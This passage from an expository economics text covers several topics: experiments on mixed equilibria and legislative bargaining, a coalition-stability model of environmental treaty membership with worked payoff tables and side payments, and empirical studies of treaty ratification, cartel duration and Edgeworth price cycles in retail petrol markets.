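In Charness's two-player game, people who believed a promise that Aumann would have dismissed were usually right. In the coalitional prisoner's dilemma, believing such promises made people easy to exploit, because another player could make a promise and then profit from breaking it with a partner's help. Team matching pennies avoids this problem because Players 1 and 2 win or lose together, which makes a private message between them credible. The few agreements that a player broke left both members of the pair worse off.

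### When pure and mixed equilibria coexist

A game may have a pure equilibrium that players have no way to reach. In the minority-of-three game, each of three players chooses X or Y, and a player who is alone in their choice gets 1 while everyone else gets 0. Every two-to-one split is a pure equilibrium, because the lone player is already winning and neither of the other two can win by switching alone. There are six of these equilibria, and each player prefers the ones in which they win. The game also has an equilibrium in which everyone tosses a fair coin, which gives each player 1/4 on average, compared with 1/3 if they took turns winning.

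In *The Minority of Three-Game* (Chmura and Güth 2011), 108 students in Jena played the game for 50 rounds with changing partners. Each student filled a virtual urn with 100 balls marked X or Y, and the computer drew one to set the student's choice. The other players saw only the drawn choice. This method let students randomize without inventing a random sequence, which people tend to do badly, and let the researchers observe the students' chosen probabilities.

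On average, students put 49.2 X balls in the urn and earned 0.254 per round, close to the 50 balls and 0.25 payoff of the coin-toss equilibrium. An average payoff of 0.254 means that somebody won in about 76% of the games. If the students had coordinated on the pure equilibria, somebody would have won every time.

Individual students behaved quite differently from these averages. The number of X balls had a standard deviation of 37, but it would have been zero if everybody had used a fair urn. One student chose 50 X balls in every round, while another often switched between 100 and 0. Chmura and Güth conclude that only about a quarter of the students decided as if by a fair coin toss. For about a third, the best description was reinforcement learning, in which people become more likely to repeat a choice the more it has earned them.

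Many different rules can therefore produce averages that match a mixed equilibrium. In the ring game, too, average play can match the equilibrium even if individual players were not choosing at random with equal probabilities.

Changing partners also made the pure equilibria harder to reach, because strangers cannot agree to take turns winning. Chmura and Güth cite an experiment by Giulio Bottazzi and Giovanna Devetag in which fixed groups of five played a similar game repeatedly. Those groups earned at least as much as the mixed equilibrium predicts, and used information about past rounds to coordinate. The results may not be directly comparable with those for three players because the groups were larger.

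### Bargaining from unequal positions

Players in the minority game start from identical positions, so the game cannot show what happens when one player is known to be weaker. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) studies such a case. Three people divide a sum by majority vote. One proposes a division, and if it fails, bargaining either moves to another round or ends with default payments. The experiment varied the number of rounds from one to three and how much players knew in advance about who would propose next.

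Under backward induction, the first proposer has a large advantage. She needs only one other vote, and she can get it from a player who expects little from the later rounds and will therefore accept little now. In one of the paper's examples, the first proposer, Alice, wins with Carol's vote while keeping the whole sum. Knowing the order of proposers should help Alice find such a player. Adding rounds should not change the basic problem, because each longer game reduces to a one-round game in which the expected results of the later rounds replace the default payments.

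Proposers in the laboratory did not exploit their position this well. Their share was smaller in two-round games than in one-round games and smaller still in three-round games, and outcomes moved towards equal division. In the three-round games, the proposer's share did not depend on how predictable the order was, although the theory implies that it should.

The paper attributes this to the difficulty of working out who is weak in a longer game, and of exploiting people who may not realize they are weak. A preference for fairness could also make divisions more equal, but it does not by itself explain why the proposer's share shrinks as the game gets longer. Because the inequality here comes from the order of proposals, the result does not show how people would behave in a simultaneous game with unequal returns, such as the contribution game in which player 3 prefers the equilibrium to full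 cooperation.

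## Evidence from treaties, cartels and price cycles

Governments and firms play for much higher stakes than laboratory subjects, often for years, and write their own agreements. Field evidence can therefore show whether the theory still holds when the players know their situation well. But it is weaker than experimental evidence, because researchers observe choices and must infer the payoffs, often by assuming part of the theory they want to test. Outside enforcement also usually affects these agreements. Trade sanctions support some treaties, and competition law works against cartels.

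### The treaty membership game

No court can force a sovereign country to keep an environmental treaty. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, treats this as the essential feature of such treaties. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, ask which groups of countries would cooperate anyway.

The usual model has two stages. Each country first decides whether to join the treaty. The members then choose the pollution cuts that maximize their combined payoff, while each outsider chooses its own cuts. A treaty is *stable* if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, given the others' membership decisions. A stable treaty is therefore a pure equilibrium of the first stage. *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?* (Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge, 2008) traces this definition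 to a 1983 analysis of cartels by Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues.

Suppose that each country's benefit equals the total cut by all countries, and that a cut of q costs the country making it q²/2. An outsider gains 1 from each unit it cuts, so it stops at q = 1, where the next unit would cost more than that. In a treaty with m members, each unit is worth m to the group, so every member cuts m. With three countries, the outcomes are:

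| Members | Cuts | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1 | – | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Two | 2, 2, 1 | 3 | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| Three | 3, 3, 3 | 4.5 | – | 13.5 |

The treaty with all three members has the largest total payoff and is Pareto efficient. It is only weakly stable, because a country gets 4.5 whether it stays or leaves, so even a small cost of membership would make leaving better. The treaty with two members is also stable, because the outsider would get no more by joining, although its joining would raise the other two countries' payoffs from 3 to 4.5.

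The third member stays because the other two would reduce their cuts from 3 to 2 if it left. If they kept cutting 3, the country that left would get 3 + 3 + 1 − 0.5 = 6.5. The model assumes that members carry out the cuts they agree on, so it only tests whether countries want to sign.

With n countries, a member of a treaty with m members gets m²/2 + n − m. If it left, it would get (m − 1)² + n − m + 1/2. Staying is therefore better by (m − 1)(3 − m)/2, and n drops out:

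| Members, including the country deciding | Gain from staying |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 |
| 4 | −1.5 |
| 5 | −4 |
| 10 | −31.5 |

The largest stable treaty thus has three members whether the world has three countries or ten. Making cuts more valuable or cheaper for every country does not change this limit either, because it multiplies every payoff in the comparison by the same factor.

A treaty with three members includes every country in a world of three but achieves little in a world of ten. With no treaty, ten countries have a total payoff of 95, and full cooperation would raise it to 500. The best stable treaty raises it to 143, which is about 12% of the possible gain. Barrett reaches a similar conclusion for resources shared by many countries, both in a model of treaty membership and in a repeated game whose punishments the players would not renegotiate.

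The limit of three depends on the functions chosen for benefits and costs, and on what the countries can put in the contract. In *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, Harstad studies a model with many periods in which countries both cut emissions and invest in clean technology. If a treaty can specify both, no more than three countries join, however patient they are. Harstad considers only strategies that ignore past behaviour unless it affects current payoffs. This rules out trigger strategies, so the result is consistent with the folk theorem.

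Larger treaties become possible if the contract fixes emissions but leaves investment to each country. Countries then invest little just before a new round of bargaining, since a country with plenty of clean technology will be asked to cut more. If one country stays out of a treaty it was expected to join, the others may sign for a single period while they wait for it to return, and invest little in the meantime. This raises pollution, which hurts the country that stayed out. With ten countries, the threat of this response can be strong enough to bring in all ten if the discount factor is at least about 0.62 and the cost of clean technology is in a suitable range.

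### Unequal countries and payments

Now let the three countries value each unit of total cuts at 2, 0.5 and 0.5, so that the sum is still 3. Full cooperation again has every country cutting 3, for the same total payoff of 13.5, but the payoffs are now very unequal:

| Country | No treaty | All three members | Leaves while the others stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 13.5 | 6 |
| 2 | 1.375 | 0 | 2.625 |
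| 3 | 1.375 | 0 | 2.625 |

Countries 2 and 3 prefer no treaty to the full one. No treaty between two countries is stable either. If country 1 signs with one of the others, that partner gets −0.375 and leaves. If countries 2 and 3 sign, country 1 wants to join, and countries 2 and 3 would then want to leave.

Side payments solve this problem because the three payoffs from leaving add up to 11.25, less than the 13.5 available. If country 1 pays 2.7 to each of the others while they remain members, the payoffs become 8.1, 2.7 and 2.7, and nobody gains by leaving. If the countries were equal, nothing would be left over, because the payoffs from leaving would add up to the full 13.5. Inequality therefore makes the treaty harder to reach without payments but easier to reach with them.

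McGinty (2007) uses the same test in *International environmental agreements among asymmetric nations*, checking whether the members' total payoff exceeds the sum of what each would get by leaving. In the model, unequal countries can also gain by trading pollution permits, which reduces the incentive to leave.

Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge solve a model with two types of country. When the types differ in how much pollution harms them, payments can support a larger treaty as the difference grows, and one or two badly affected countries make all the payments. When the types differ only in the cost of cutting emissions, payments add little, because the incentive to leave grows faster than the money available as the treaty gets larger.

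They find that without payments, usually only countries of the same type sign together. The exception is a pair, one of each type, whose damages are not too different. In the example above, a country would stay in such a pair only if its partner valued cuts at most √2 (about 1.41) times as much as it did.

Pavlova and de Zeeuw (2013) let countries differ both in what they gain from emitting and in the damage they suffer. Large treaties can then be stable without payments. But the additional members gain a lot from emitting, suffer little damage and contribute hardly anything, so a treaty with many signatories can still produce only a small gain.

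### What ratifications reveal

Real treaties are much larger than the model predicts. Harstad puts the average environmental treaty at 25 countries, and more than three quarters have more than five. Economists call this mismatch the paradox of international agreements.

Wide participation in treaties would refute the model only if the treaties required much more than the countries would have done anyway. *The Participation Dilemma*, by Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, surveys the empirical studies and finds mixed evidence. Some studies find that a treaty reduced pollution below the level expected without cooperation, while others find no such effect. Treaties differ so much that their strictness is hard to measure, so researchers often can't tell whether a well-supported treaty achieved cooperation or only listed what its members already planned to do.

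Comparisons between treaties partly fit the theory. Stricter obligations reduce the number of ratifications, as free-riding would imply, and financial help for poorer countries raises it, as the theory of side payments predicts. Monitoring and enforcement provisions do not seem to deter countries from ratifying. Scarpa reports in *An empirical analysis of participation in international environmental agreements* that regional agreements are two and a half times more likely to be ratified than global ones. This is consistent with small groups cooperating more easily, though regional treaties also deal with different problems.

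In the basic model, the gain from joining a treaty falls as more countries join, and turns negative after the third. But Bellelli and colleagues report that countries become more likely to ratify when others do, especially when those others are neighbours or large powers. One estimate is that the probability of ratification rises by as much as 80% if all of a country's neighbours have ratified. This may be because neighbours want the same things, a similarity that statistical controls can only partly remove. If the effect is real, treaty-making resembles the Stag Hunt in that each player's reason to join grows with the number who already have.

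Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, infers governments' payoffs from the dates they ratified a treaty. The model assumes that the net benefit of membership grows over time, so each government waits until joining is worthwhile. For the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the model implies that countries' ratifications encouraged one another, bringing ratification forward by an average of 12%, or 208 days. Trade links alone shortened the wait by 11%.

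The Montreal Protocol also banned trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that had not ratified, which made staying out less attractive as membership grew. In the model with ten equal countries, where each gets 50 from full cooperation, such a penalty would have to lower an outsider's payoff by at least 31.5 to keep all ten in the treaty. The protocol is thus good evidence that a treaty can change the game its members are playing, but it provides little evidence about how they would have behaved without the ban.

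Werth, Russo and Miessi Sanches (2024), in *Bandwagon Effects in International Environmental Agreements*, extend the approach to global treaties from 1980 to 2020. In their model, countries can differ, and they can leave treaties as well as join them. They simulate how a treaty that includes every country would form faster if each ratification encouraged others more strongly.

### How long cartels last

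Firms in a cartel agree to raise prices or restrict output, and each could usually gain by secretly selling more. Where cartels are illegal, the members can't sue one another, so the agreement has to be self-enforcing.

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews the research on cartels and finds that they last about five years on average, though many collapse quickly and many others survive for more than ten. Cheating sometimes breaks them up, but more often new firms enter the market, or conditions change and the members can't agree on how to adjust. This pattern resembles the unequal contribution game, where player 3 would refuse the agreement, more than the equal one, where everybody signs and then cheats.

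In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), the same two economists analysed modern international cartels. Cartels that planned to compensate members when sales drifted from the agreed shares were less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheating were more likely to. Punishment may still be useful, because a trigger strategy that works never leads to actual punishment, so retaliation shows up mainly in cartels that are already failing.

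These samples consist largely of discovered cartels and omit secret ones that were never caught. When the authorities end a cartel, its recorded duration is only the minimum time it would have lasted without their intervention.

Court records describe the vitamin cartels of the 1990s in detail. Three unequal firms, Roche, BASF and Rhône-Poulenc, ran the vitamin A cartel. According to the European Commission's 2001 decision, members that had sold well above their quota had to compensate by buying from the others. Such purchases are conditional side payments that are easy to disguise as ordinary trade.

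Mitsuru Igami and Takuo Sugaya, in *Measuring the Incentive to Collude* (2022), estimated vitamin producers' costs and demand, then calculated whether each firm gained more by colluding than by cheating and facing a price war. For vitamin A, colluding was better until the prosecutions of 1999. For vitamin C, the incentive to collude had probably turned negative by 1995, when that cartel collapsed as exports from China grew. Their simulations also suggest that a merger could have made the vitamin C cartel either more or less stable, because the effect depended on cost differences between the firms as well as the number of firms.

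The calculations match the order of events, but they rest on an assumed form of punishment that nobody observed while the cartels were working.

Unequal firms can also compensate one another without money. Robert Clark and Jean-François Houde's *Collusion with Asymmetric Retailers* (2013) uses court documents from Canadian petrol cartels, including summaries of the participants' conversations. The cartels let stronger retailers raise their prices later than the rest. During the delay, their lower prices drew customers from the others, which gave the stronger retailers a larger share of the gains and less reason to cheat.

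### Fuel prices that fall slowly and jump

In some cities, petrol stations undercut one another in small steps for days, then prices jump within a day or so and the undercutting starts again. This looks like the ring game, in which some player always wants to move, but it doesn't prove that the underlying game has no pure equilibrium.

Suppose three identical stations each set a margin per tank in whole cents. Twelve drivers each want one tank and buy from the cheapest station, with ties shared equally. If every station charges a margin of 1 cent, each sells four tanks and earns 4 cents. This is a pure equilibrium, because a station that raised its margin would lose every customer and one that cut it to 0 would earn nothing. All three would earn much more if they all charged a high margin, but any of them could then take the whole market by charging a cent less.

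The pure equilibrium can disappear if the stations have limited capacity, as the economist Francis Edgeworth argued in the nineteenth century. Suppose each station can serve only five of the twelve drivers, who will accept a margin of up to 11. If the other two stations undercut a station that charges 11, it still serves the two remaining drivers and earns 22, which is more than it would earn by sharing the market at any margin of 5 or less. At a shared margin of 6 or more, a station earns more by undercutting the others. No set of unequal margins is an equilibrium either, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

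Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed in 1988 that prices can also cycle without capacity limits. In their model, two firms take turns setting prices, and each looks ahead and responds to the other's current price. In some equilibria the price stays constant. In others, the firms undercut each other until almost no profit is left. Each firm then randomizes over when to raise its price, hoping the other will do so first, because the first to raise its price loses sales for a while.

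Several studies find cycles like this. Michael Noel tracked gasoline prices in 19 Canadian cities over 574 weeks in *Edgeworth Price Cycles, Cost-Based Pricing, and Sticky Pricing in Retail Gasoline Markets* (2007). Prices cycled in more than 40% of the sample, and cycles were more common where there were more small firms. In the rest of the sample, prices followed costs or hardly moved.

From 2001, a law in Perth, Australia, required all petrol stations to set their prices at the same time and keep them for 24 hours. In a 2009 study, Zhongmin Wang compared prices before and after the change. He found that the price cycles continued, and that the pattern of who raised prices first was consistent with randomizing. This suggests that the cycles don't come only from stations reacting to one another within the day.

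In *Learning to Coordinate* (2019), David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos studied fifteen years of station prices in the same city. Over about three years, the largest firms used price leadership and experiments to establish a regular pattern in which prices jumped on Thursdays and then fell by about two cents a litre a day. Their margins rose, and the price cycle continued as a way of coordinating.

The fuel evidence therefore favours an equilibrium in dynamic strategies over the lack of a pure equilibrium as the explanation for the price cycles. A station loses sales at once when it raises its price well above its rivals', but the increase makes sense if it expects them to follow. A station short of capacity might raise its price anyway, but capacity limits don't explain why the jumps in Perth settled on one day of the week. However, the studies record only prices, and quite different plans,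 including some collusive ones, can produce the same sequence of prices.
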